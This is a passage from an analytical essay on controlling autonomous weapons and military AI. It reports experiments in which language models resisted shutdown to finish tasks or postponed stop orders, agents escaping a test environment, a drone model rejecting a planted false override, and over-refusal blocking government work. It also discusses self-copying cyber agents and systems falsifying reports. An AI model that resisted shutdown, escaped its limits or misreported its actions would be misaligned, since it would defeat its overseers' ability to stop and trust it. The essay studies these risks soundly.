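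If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to approve only on the new system, for an average score of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So the best joint plan sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational person. The person shares in the higher score, which is partly an argument for giving machines some autonomy. But Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the person more information made the machine defer less, so better video would not reliably fix the problem.

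An unreliable link can also remove the machine's incentive to ask its operator. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, notes that a machine may receive "yes" when the person said "no", or the reverse. In the strike example, asking a perfect operator loses its advantage once the link reverses more than a third of the answers. If the machine is 99 percent sure of its target, reversing about one answer in fifty is enough to remove that advantage. Jamming more often blocks an answer than reverses it, and if silence counts as a no, asking over a jammed link has no value. Neth adds that a machine built to give extra weight to the worst case may rationally avoid information that could mislead it, in which case it has no reason to ask.

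### Which weapons could resist

A system has to meet some conditions before any of this applies to it. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, contrasts MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, with a more capable imagined robot. MuZero does not know that people could shut it down and could not prevent them, so whatever it is trying to achieve makes no difference. The robot has information about its off switch and some means of interfering with it. (To say that a machine knows or wants something here means only that it behaves as if it did.)

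A drone that recognises targets is much closer to MuZero, because its software has no concept of an operator, an order or its own shutdown. The Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia did not even have a link for receiving orders. Such a weapon can malfunction, but it can't work out that an order to stop would prevent it from hitting a target. Trial-and-error training in a simulation could in principle produce a drone that avoided orders without having any of these concepts, but only if the simulation rewarded it for doing so, as in Hamilton's story.

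A longer mission can also give a system more reason to resist being stopped. Thornley proved that, under some fairly ordinary assumptions, an agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent its shutdown, and that more patient agents will give up more to do so. An attack drone's mission may be over in minutes, but a system that ran an air campaign for weeks would lose far more of its goal if someone stopped it on the first day.

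Thorstad objects that this leaves out the effect of the order itself. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting off the ground than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a machine can infer from an order to stop that people expect something bad to happen if it carries on. A machine that gives enough weight to their wishes would stop, even if it would otherwise prefer to continue. This objection is reasonable for a machine that has learned to respect people's wishes, but it doesn't help with one whose goal contains the kind of error Carey describes.

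Language models meet Thornley's conditions much more easily. They have learned from text about operators, radio masts and off switches, and they can take a mission in ordinary words and plan the steps. Some already fly real drones. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026), researchers connected language models to two aircraft through standard autopilot software. When they planted a false "system override" among the model's inputs, the model declined to follow it and the aircraft never armed its motors. The model was right to reject a forged order, but it would be a serious failure if it rejected a genuine one.

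### Resistance in language models

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this rarer but did not end it in simulation.

Palisade, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, had found the same behaviour earlier in tests without a robot. Schlatter et al. (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs, according to Thorstad. When the user told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3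 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Oddly, models were less likely to obey this instruction when it came in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions.

Researchers at Google DeepMind doubted that the models were trying to preserve themselves. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they rebuilt the test for their company's Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied in 7 percent of runs at first, and in 84 percent when the user warned it that it might be shut down and must allow this. Its written reasoning showed it trying to finish the maths, which the user had also asked for, so the researchers told it that the shutdown took priority over everything else and explained how to comply. It then complied in all 1,000 runs, even when they said that they would wipe it and replace it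 with a newer model. The same wording worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. All three models also complied every time when the shutdown came after they had finished the task.

This is good evidence against a strong drive to survive, though the researchers do not rule out a weak one. It is weaker evidence against the reasoning in Hamilton's story. A reader replying to Google DeepMind's post argued that the models had reasoned that shutdown would get in the way of the task, which is exactly what people worry about, and that clear instructions had merely outweighed this reasoning. One of the researchers answered that this was a narrow conclusion about a single task, not a sign of a general tendency.

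The two sides agree on most of the facts. A model that blocks a shutdown to finish its maths is resisting in the sense used here, whether or not it has any interest in its own survival. The remedy depends on why it resists. If the cause is unclear priorities, operators can do a lot to prevent it by saying which order comes first. But a soldier with a failing radio may not have time to write a careful order, and Google DeepMind's researchers themselves warn that ambiguous instructions could lead to accidents when models act in the real world.

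### Tests on the models of 2026

The models in that dispute date from 2025. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models in October 2026. The researchers took records of AI systems partway through software tasks, inserted an order to stop, and recorded what each model did next. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from its real operator. They ran 63,000 trials using six versions of the order, from a plain "stop now" to a warning that the budget was running out.

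Most models nearly always stopped. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol failed to comply in at most 0.3 percent of trials on each of the three sets of tasks. Grok 4.6 failed in at most 0.4 percent. A predecessor of Grok 4.6 had often resisted in Palisade's test, but the two tests differ too much to compare directly. The Chinese open-weight model Qwen 3.8 had the highest failure rate, 11.7 percent on command-line tasks.

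Some failures look like a milder form of what Hamilton described. In 12 to 26 percent of failures, depending on the tasks, the model's stated reason was that the task came first. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, took the budget warning as a reason to hurry and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In recorded sessions with real programmers, about 61 percent of the failures came after the signature check had confirmed that the order was genuine. Nearly a fifth of the failures in those sessions were more innocent, with models agreeing to stop but choosing the command for postponing the stop.

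The low rates are encouraging but cover only part of the problem. Biyani and colleagues tested whether a model stops when an order arrives, so a model that manipulated its operator into never giving the order would get a perfect score. The models may also have recognised the tests. Two other AI systems, which the researchers used as judges, rated most of the benchmark transcripts very likely to be evaluations. Recent models also sometimes break other limits in pursuit of a goal. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems, apparently to learn how a program was scoring them.

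Models failed much more often when they had no way to check who had sent the order. On the command-line tasks, Fable 5's failure rate rose from zero to 23 percent and Qwen's to 47.5 percent. Across all the models, 77 percent of the failures without a signature check were silent, meaning the model simply carried on working. Biyani and colleagues also hid false stop orders in files that the models read while working. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been among the more obedient models, stopped for 26 of the 32 false orders, while Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none.

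An army that put such a model in charge of weapons would face the same trade-off as the drone boats' designers between making the machine easy to stop and making it hard to fool. Checking the signature on an order helps with both, as long as the link and the codes still work.

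## Weapons built to refuse orders, and weapons that never refuse

Armies try to prevent all the failures described so far, but they also require soldiers to refuse clearly illegal orders. A soldier who shoots prisoners on command can't escape punishment by pointing to the command. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, following orders is no defence if the order was manifestly unlawful, and orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always are. American courts-martial ask whether a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known that the order was illegal. The duty to refuse is narrow, because soldiers must presume that an order is lawful unless it is obviously illegal.

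A weapon built to decline such an order would be refusing, rather than malfunctioning or resisting. People disagree about whether anyone should build one.

### The case for refusal

In 2007, the roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, began publishing a design built around an "ethical governor", a program that sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out. It is named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. The governor checks each proposal against prohibitions from the laws of war and the mission's rules, such as a ban on firing at hospitals, and blocks the attack if it violates any of them. It also checks that the mission's orders call for the attack. Then it estimates the harm to civilians, looks for a weapon or aiming point that would reduce it, and withholds permission if the harm would still be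 out of proportion to the military gain. A commander can overrule a refusal but must explicitly take responsibility.

Arkin compares robots with human soldiers, who sometimes kill unlawfully out of fear, anger or revenge. He argues that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire in uncertain cases, even if the enemy then destroys it.

Guide dogs suggest a more flexible kind of refusal. A guide dog that notices a car coming won't step into the road when its handler tells it to, because its trainers taught it to put the handler's safety first. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI systems working with people should have a similar ability, and divides it into five steps. Mirsky's examples include guide robots and warehouse robots, but the steps also fit a weapon. Suppose an officer orders a drone to destroy a lorry at a crossroads:

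1. The drone has a standing objective, which is to spare civilians.
2. It has an immediate objective, which is to destroy the lorry.
3. It infers the officer's plan, which is to hit the crossroads now.
4. It checks the plan against both objectives and finds a conflict, because a bus has stopped beside the lorry.
5. It looks for a way to settle the conflict, perhaps by proposing to wait until the bus has gone. It overrides the order only if nothing else will work.

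The fifth step probably provides most of the benefit, since an officer who had not noticed the bus would want to hear about it. But asking the officer takes time and a working communications link. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia had no link, so even with perfect judgement it could only have attacked or not attacked.

### The case against

A weapon that can refuse unlawful orders can also refuse lawful ones by mistake, and it may do so far more often. Suppose commanders give 10,000 orders to fire, ten of them plainly unlawful. The machine refuses nine of those ten, but also 2 percent of the lawful orders. It would refuse about 209 orders, about 200 of them by mistake. These figures are invented, but mistaken refusals will outnumber correct ones whenever unlawful orders are rare enough. Officers who saw more than twenty mistaken refusals for every correct one would get used to overruling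 the machine, and might well overrule its correct refusals too.

A weapon may also be unable to judge whether a strike is lawful. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, suggests in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* that making a weapon effective is much easier than making it able to follow international law, which he thinks may require AI as capable as a human. Language models have become much better at legal reasoning since the article was published, but the lawfulness of a strike often depends on facts that a camera can't show, such as whether the people in a building are prisoners. An enemy who learned the weapon's rules could also exploit them, for example by painting red crosses on tanks.

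On Mirsky's scale, how far a system may disobey depends on how much autonomy it has. A system with little autonomy can only ignore an unsafe instruction. One with more autonomy may break the constraints on its own operation, like a warehouse robot that smashes through its fence to get explosives away from a fire. A system at the top of the scale could reject its mission altogether. Few people would want a weapon that could break its constraints or reject its mission.

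### Aguirre's dilemma and two orders

Aguirre combines these arguments into a dilemma. If a weapon can disobey a direct order, people may be unable to correct it when it is wrong. If it can't, one existing barrier to atrocity disappears, because a human soldier might have refused. (Aguirre does not consider this the main reason to worry about autonomous weapons, and gives more weight to how cheaply they could kill and how they could make war more likely.)

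A president might order a drone unit to fire on several thousand unarmed protesters in a square. A general might order the same unit to cease fire at six o'clock because the two sides have agreed a truce.

| Design | Order to fire on the crowd | Order to cease fire |
|---|---|---|
| Never refuses | Fires | Stops |
| May refuse any order it judges to be wrong | Holds fire, if it recognises the crime | May carry on |
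| May refuse to fire, but never to stop | Holds fire, if it recognises the crime | Stops |

A weapon with the second design might keep fighting after six o'clock because it calculates that the enemy is about to break the truce and kill the people in a nearby village. It might be right, but it would also keep fighting if it had misread the situation, and the general can't tell which is the case.

The third design seems to avoid the dilemma, and Arkin's governor comes close to it, since the governor can only block attacks. But holding fire can also be dangerous. If a Patriot battery declined to shoot at an incoming missile because it suspected the missile was an airliner, everyone underneath would be undefended. A weapon that always stops when told to would also stop for a traitor who ordered a city's defenders to stand down. And a system capable of resistance might not keep to a rule that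 lets it refuse orders to fire but not orders to stop. For most attack weapons these risks look worth accepting, but whoever controls the software can also remove the weapon's ability to refuse.

### An army that obeys one person

The danger in the first row of the table grows with the size of the force. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that millions of AI-controlled armed drones could defeat any army and suppress dissent at home by following every citizen. A handful of people could command such a force without anyone else's cooperation. Amodei also accepted that democracies can legitimately use these weapons to defend themselves. In the essay, he called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order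 on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Rulers have always needed other people to kill for them, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Refusal does not always stop an attack. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the army replaced him and killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

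The more people a ruler needs to carry out a crackdown, the more likely it is that someone will refuse. If it needs ten commanders, and each has a one in five chance of refusing, all ten will obey only about 11 percent of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). If it needs one drone operator with the same chance of refusing, it will go ahead 80 percent of the time, and if the ruler can give the order without an operator, nobody is left to refuse. Real commanders don't decide independently, since one refusal may encourage others or frighten them, so the calculation shows only the direction of the effect.

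Perfectly obedient weapons could make a tyranny last by removing some of the usual ways tyrannies end. A machine army would not split, join the protesters or mount a coup of its own. But tyrants still die, and the economist Bryan Caplan has argued that changes of leader did much to soften the totalitarian states of the twentieth century. Foreign powers can also defeat a tyrant or set an example that undermines the regime. A permanent tyranny would have to solve the problem of succession, face no serious rivals abroad, and have either loyal technicians or machines that maintain themselves. Aguirre thinks it is unclear whether autonomous weapons would make states that use them against their own citizens more stable or less.

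An obedient army would not be enough to make tyranny permanent, but it would remove one of the main obstacles. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), counts a dystopia from which humanity could never recover as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction, and such a dystopia could arise even if every weapon obeyed its orders.

Weapons built to refuse orders could protect people from such a ruler only if the ruler could not have that ability removed, so it matters who is allowed to build limits into military AI. That question became the subject of a legal fight in 2026.

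### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for military users always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two bans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible.

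On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Hegseth also had it designated a supply chain risk. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) describes that label as typically reserved for foreign adversaries.

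Contract terms, trained refusals and disobedience by a weapon are easy to confuse. A contract term is a customer's promise not to use the model in some way, and it doesn't change how the model behaves. A trained refusal is part of the model, which declines certain requests whatever the contract allows. Disobedience by a weapon is a malfunction or resistance in a fielded system, and nobody in this dispute accused Claude of that.

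The red lines were contract terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the department used Claude. Claude is also trained to refuse some requests, but Anthropic made the government version less inclined to refuse than the civilian one. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, quotes the company's statement that this version is less likely to decline tasks such as military operations and threat analysis.

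The government's case treated these categories as one, with some reason. In a memorandum of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. He later cited a question that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. He also said Anthropic had told the department in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. If that account is right, the department had good grounds for concern, because there is no time to wait for an exception by phone when a missile is incoming.

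Anthropic replied in April that it could not interfere with Claude once the department had deployed it. Strong evidence supported this. The deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or read what users type. To change its behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers would test before anyone used it in operations. In the California case, the government offered no evidence that Anthropic could interfere, and it eventually backed away from that claim.

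### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so two courts heard the dispute. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found that arguing openly over a contract was no reason to suspect a company of sabotage. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

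On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the government by two votes to one. Its case involved a broader law, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training a model not to perform certain tasks as manipulating it, even if the motive is good. The majority answered the point about deployed models by saying that the department will need new versions, and Anthropic trains each one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court as writing that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

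The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Lin mostly considered whether Anthropic would sabotage its product, while the appeals judges considered what its next model might refuse to do. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably worried that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. This is the drawback of the third design in the table, in which a weapon may fail to fire when it should.

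The court had weaker evidence that this could happen with Claude. The majority noted that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from performing some tasks for government users. The example the government repeatedly cited in California came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The incident was very different from a missile battery failing to fire, but it shows that trained refusals can unintentionally block legitimate government work.

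### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that commanders need to know before a battle what their equipment will do, and testing can't cover every situation. This applies even if Anthropic isn't malicious. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. A company's executives answer to neither, and a future company might train its models to refuse for worse reasons than Anthropic's.

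Anthropic's defenders can reply that it disclosed its limits in advance and offered to help the department switch suppliers. As Lin pointed out, the department was always free to buy elsewhere, so it did not need to label the company a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, the ruling could discourage companies from building in refusals that might one day stop an unlawful order. But the department had asked only for lawful uses, so Anthropic was not refusing to help with a crime. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* argues for setting limits through legislation instead. A law could bind the department and every supplier, and voters could hold someone responsible for it.

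Other companies have set different limits. xAI agreed to have none, according to the legal publication Lawfare. OpenAI's July 2026 principles bar using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", as Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. But Lawfare found that the contract language OpenAI published earlier applied this limit only where law or department policy already required human control, and Hegseth can rewrite the policy.

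Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case, and 17 former national security officials supported the request. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The designation upheld in Washington still stands. The Pentagon had planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A win for the company might therefore come after its models have gone.

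## What limits the damage of an uncontrolled weapon, and what removes the limits

Suppose a weapon is attacking the wrong targets and no order can stop it, whatever the reason. It can still do only so much harm before it runs out of something it needs or somebody destroys it. For a single weapon, a rough ceiling is:

deaths ≤ munitions on board × most deaths per munition

An attack drone with one warhead can attack only once. An uncrewed jet carrying four bombs, each able to kill 50 people, could kill 200 (these figures are illustrative). That would be a terrible accident, but a local one, because the jet couldn't bomb anyone else until somebody loaded more bombs.

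### Fuel, ammunition and people

Fuel or battery charge limits how far a weapon can go and for how long. A drone that flies at 90 kilometres an hour on a 40-minute battery can't get more than 60 kilometres from its launch point, so a commander who loses contact with it knows roughly who is in danger and when the danger will end. Larger aircraft can go much further but need runways, spare parts and regular maintenance. Mines need no fuel or upkeep and can kill people decades after a war, but they stay where soldiers put them. A drone that could land beside a road, switch off its motors and wait would have some of a mine's endurance and could also move.

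People can refuse to refuel a weapon that has gone wrong, or unplug it between missions. Once it is in the air, they can jam it or shoot it down. The enemy will usually be trying to stop it too, though automatic defences that fire back can widen the fight. The weapon's own side may react more slowly if its air defences identify the weapon as friendly.

Slow approvals can also delay people trying to stop an uncontrolled weapon. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to speed up approvals for counter-drone equipment, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The obstacles included permission to connect equipment to military networks, access to radio frequencies, and safety and legal reviews. Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. The order is about hostile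 drones, but a base waiting for permission to use a jammer can't use it on its own uncontrolled drones either.

Dubber and Lazar (2025) conclude in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that a single rogue weapon is "more like an industrial accident than a catastrophic loss-of-control scenario", because it needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance. The South African anti-aircraft gun fits this comparison, since it killed nine soldiers in a moment and then did no more harm. But the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, also an industrial accident, killed thousands of people because the plant stored tonnes of a poisonous chemical next to a city. The comparison covers only one weapon at a time, and how reassuring it is depends on what that weapon carries.

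### One fault in many machines

If an army sends out 1,000 drones, each with a 0.1 percent chance of failing on a mission, it should expect one failure per mission on average (1,000 × 0.001 = 1). The average is the same whether the drones fail independently or all fail together because of a defect in their common software. But if they fail independently, usually no more than a few will fail on any mission, whereas the shared defect would cause no failures on most missions and 1,000 failures on about one mission in 1,000.

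| On one mission | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no drone fails | 37 percent | 99.9 percent |
| Chance that ten or more fail | About one in nine million | One in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | Practically zero | One in 1,000 |

If the drones' faults are independent, operators deal with one or two stray drones on most missions. If the drones share a fault, none stray on 999 missions out of 1,000, but on the other one operators have to stop 1,000 drones at once. Defences that could easily shoot down one stray drone might not cope with so many.

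Shared faults are also harder to find. Over 100 test missions, independent faults would give engineers about 100 failures to study, but the shared fault would have a 90 percent chance of not appearing at all. To be 95 percent confident that it occurs less than once in 1,000 missions, testers would have to fly about 3,000 missions without seeing it.

Real fleets fall in between. If a tenth of each drone's risk came from a shared fault, the whole fleet would fail together about once in 10,000 missions. Software faults usually appear under particular conditions rather than at random, such as on a certain date, when the drone meets an unfamiliar kind of camouflage, or when it loses a satellite signal. The chance of failure therefore depends on how often the army meets those conditions, and an enemy who discovered them could create them on purpose.

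But most shared faults would not cause a massacre. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. If the same thing happened to a fleet of drones, they would probably fall out of the sky. A more dangerous fault would leave the drones able to fly, aim and fire, but make them choose the wrong targets or fail to obey an order to stop.

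Armies are making their weapons more alike. Ukrainian intelligence has found Nvidia's Jetson computers in a Russian attack drone, a Shahed variant and a cruise missile, according to the Hindustan Times. This is only weak evidence that the weapons share a fault, because the same computer can run different targeting software. Shared software is a greater concern. The US Air Force has separated the autonomy software of its new uncrewed jets from the airframes so that it can load new tactics as updates. A bad update could reach many aircraft quickly. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that guidance in force since September 2026 makes reusing existing software the default across the Pentagon.

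Reusing code also has safety benefits, because more people examine it and one correction can protect every weapon that uses it. The guidance requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. The Air Force's approach could even make its fleet more varied, because one of its jets has already switched between two companies' autonomy programs in flight. If half of a 1,000-drone fleet ran each program, a fault in one would affect 500 drones, unless the other program had the same fault.

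### Jamming and the power to recall

A radio link lets an operator stop a weapon, but it also gives the enemy something to jam. As an invented example, suppose jamming and other defences stop 70 of every 100 radio-controlled drones, but only 20 of every 100 that need no link. Removing the link then gets 80 drones to their targets instead of 30, but the commander can no longer recall any of them, which might matter for one drone in a hundred. An army under heavy jamming would accept an exchange like that, as Russia apparently did with the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia.

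A drone designed to work without a radio signal resists enemy jamming of its command link, but its own side can't recall it. This design also weakens one of the limits on an uncontrolled weapon, because neither side can bring the drone down by jamming that link. Unless they can disrupt its navigation, they have to physically hit it.

A compromise is to keep the communications link and let onboard software take over if it fails. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that in June 2026 the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said ten drones cut off from their link had used AI to find and attack targets, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. But with this design, an enemy can make a supervised weapon unsupervised by jamming the link. Designers could instead make the drone land or fly home when it loses contact, as many civilian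 drones do, but then jamming would stop the attack.

An operator who controls a drone through a fibre-optic cable can still call off an attack when the enemy is jamming radio signals, but the drone can go only as far as the cable, which may also snag or break. A timer that disarms the drone after 30 minutes works at any distance and needs no signal that the enemy could jam. If a truce began after 20 minutes, the drone could still attack a target it found at 25, but the danger would end at 30.

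### Weapons that keep learning

Most AI systems learn from a fixed set of data before anyone uses them, so testers can examine the same software that will be used in combat. A continual learning system keeps changing as it receives new data. Ayeza Areej, a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies in Islamabad, argues in Homeland Security News Wire that certifying such a weapon may mean little once it has been in combat, because testers approved an earlier version.

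A drone might learn over a week of fighting that vehicles driving at night without headlights are usually military. This would be useful until civilians started turning off their headlights to hide from drones. An enemy could also use decoys or camouflage to teach the drone something false. The operators might see only that the drone was hitting more targets, without knowing that some were the wrong ones.

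Learning can make a shared fault more or less likely, depending on how the fleet learns. If each drone learns alone, 1,000 identical drones gradually become different from one another. Nobody has tested them in their new form, but they are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time. If the drones pool what they learn, each improves faster, but one false lesson can reach all of them. Areej acknowledges that the recent cases in Ukraine did not involve weapons that adapted to battlefield data, so the danger from learning applies to future systems.

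Areej recommends continuous monitoring, and the Pentagon's guidelines encourage it. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the office responsible for teaching the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. Ten projects are a small sample, and not all of them are weapons. Some were also at an early stage, but monitoring is easier to plan at the start than to add later.

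### Machines that supply other machines

An uncontrolled weapon could do more damage if other machines refuelled, rearmed and repaired it. AI is already used in organising maintenance and supply lines, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Boeing has won $552 million for a new uncrewed refuelling aircraft, according to a headline published alongside Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

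Neither example comes close to removing the limit. An uncrewed tanker can keep a jet in the air for longer, but it can't resupply the jet with bombs. Software that plans deliveries still relies on people to drive lorries, load weapons and replace worn parts. To keep fighting without human help, a fleet would need machines for every step from the factory to the runway, and people could still stop supplies at any step they controlled.

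That protection works only if the people know something is wrong. A ground crew that sees a routine order on a screen will probably load the bombs. If a faulty jet falsely reports that it attacked the correct targets, the crew may unknowingly send it out to do more harm. With an ordinary malfunction, this mistake would probably last a few missions, until reports from the ground contradicted the jet's. A capable system that was pursuing its own goal might falsify those reports too.

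### Software that can copy itself

Software needs no ammunition and can copy itself. For this reason, Dubber and Lazar worry more about military cyber agents than about drones. These agents are AI systems that plan and carry out attacks on computer networks without human direction.

They expect states to build such agents because threatening a rival's electricity, fuel and water is a powerful way to coerce it. A small country that couldn't afford nuclear weapons might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its government or cut it off from the internet. Fear of falling behind could push states to deploy agents before testing them properly.

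The damage a drone can do is limited mostly by what it carries at take-off, but a software agent that can copy itself could keep increasing the damage it can do. If people lost control of a single copy in one data centre, they could switch off the computer. But if the agent had spread across many networks, because its designers wanted it to or because it had found that this helped with its task, the remaining copies could replace any that defenders deleted. Defenders would have to find every copy, and might never be sure that they had.

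Dubber and Lazar acknowledge gaps in this argument. When they wrote, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. AI tools could do much of the work separately, but no system could reliably make the decisions in the final stage of an operation. Running one large model in pieces on distant computers is also slow, because the pieces have to exchange so much data. They regard these as engineering problems that a well-funded state might solve within a few years. The gap in autonomy has probably narrowed since then, given the OpenAI agents' break-in at another company in July 2026, but that incident does not show that an agent could survive for months on computers whose owners were trying to remove it.

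One objection is that autonomous agents are too fragile, because AI systems make mistakes in unfamiliar situations and defenders can feed them false information. Dubber and Lazar answer that computer networks are more orderly than battlefields, because data travels in standard, labelled formats. They point to WannaCry and NotPetya, two simple self-spreading programs that caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017, although neither could adapt. These cases show that harmful software can spread around the world, but they are weaker evidence about AI agents. Both programs were tiny and could run on ordinary office computers, while a capable language model usually needs far more memory and processing power. Most of the machines an agent could break into would therefore be unable to run another copy of it.

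People could also detect the copies because the models are so large. Dubber and Lazar reply that past intruders moved hundreds of gigabytes out of large organisations before anyone noticed. But a running AI model keeps using electricity and processor time after the transfer ends, so somebody may eventually investigate why an expensive computer is always busy.

Differences between systems are another obstacle. Power stations and waterworks use equipment of different ages and makes, so a method that works against one may fail against the next. An agent that could adapt would cope with this variety better than WannaCry did, but it would have to work out how to attack each new system separately, which would give defenders time. The protection is weaker where many utilities have bought the same software and so share its faults. An agent that shut down a region's electricity would also shut down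 its own copies there, except on computers with backup power. Dubber and Lazar give this physical limit little attention.

Defenders can do a lot in advance to limit the damage. Dubber and Lazar recommend dividing networks into separate sections, so that a breach at a waterworks can't spread to a power station, and keeping manual controls that staff can use if the computers fail. They also recommend AI tools that look for unusual activity. Much of this is old advice that companies have often ignored because of the cost. Dubber and Lazar don't think a ban would be enough, because cyber weapons are cheap, easy to deny and difficult to inspect. A state that revealed how its weapon worked would make it useless, since everyone would fix the weakness it exploits.

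Even if the argument is right about control, it doesn't establish how many people would die. The $14 billion of damage in 2017 is about 0.14 percent of the $10 trillion that Bostrom and Ćirković considered clearly a global catastrophe. Dubber and Lazar define catastrophe more broadly and put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, near the bottom of the scale. A long loss of power and water in several countries could plausibly kill more than that. But to kill a million people, the agent would have to break in and then defeat repairs and emergency supplies for weeks or months.

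### What the rules require

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator before continuing. A drone with no link to an operator can't get that input, so it must end the attack. It would need only a clock and accurate navigation to detect that it had passed the limits, but if an enemy fed it false position data, it might calculate that it was still in the right area.

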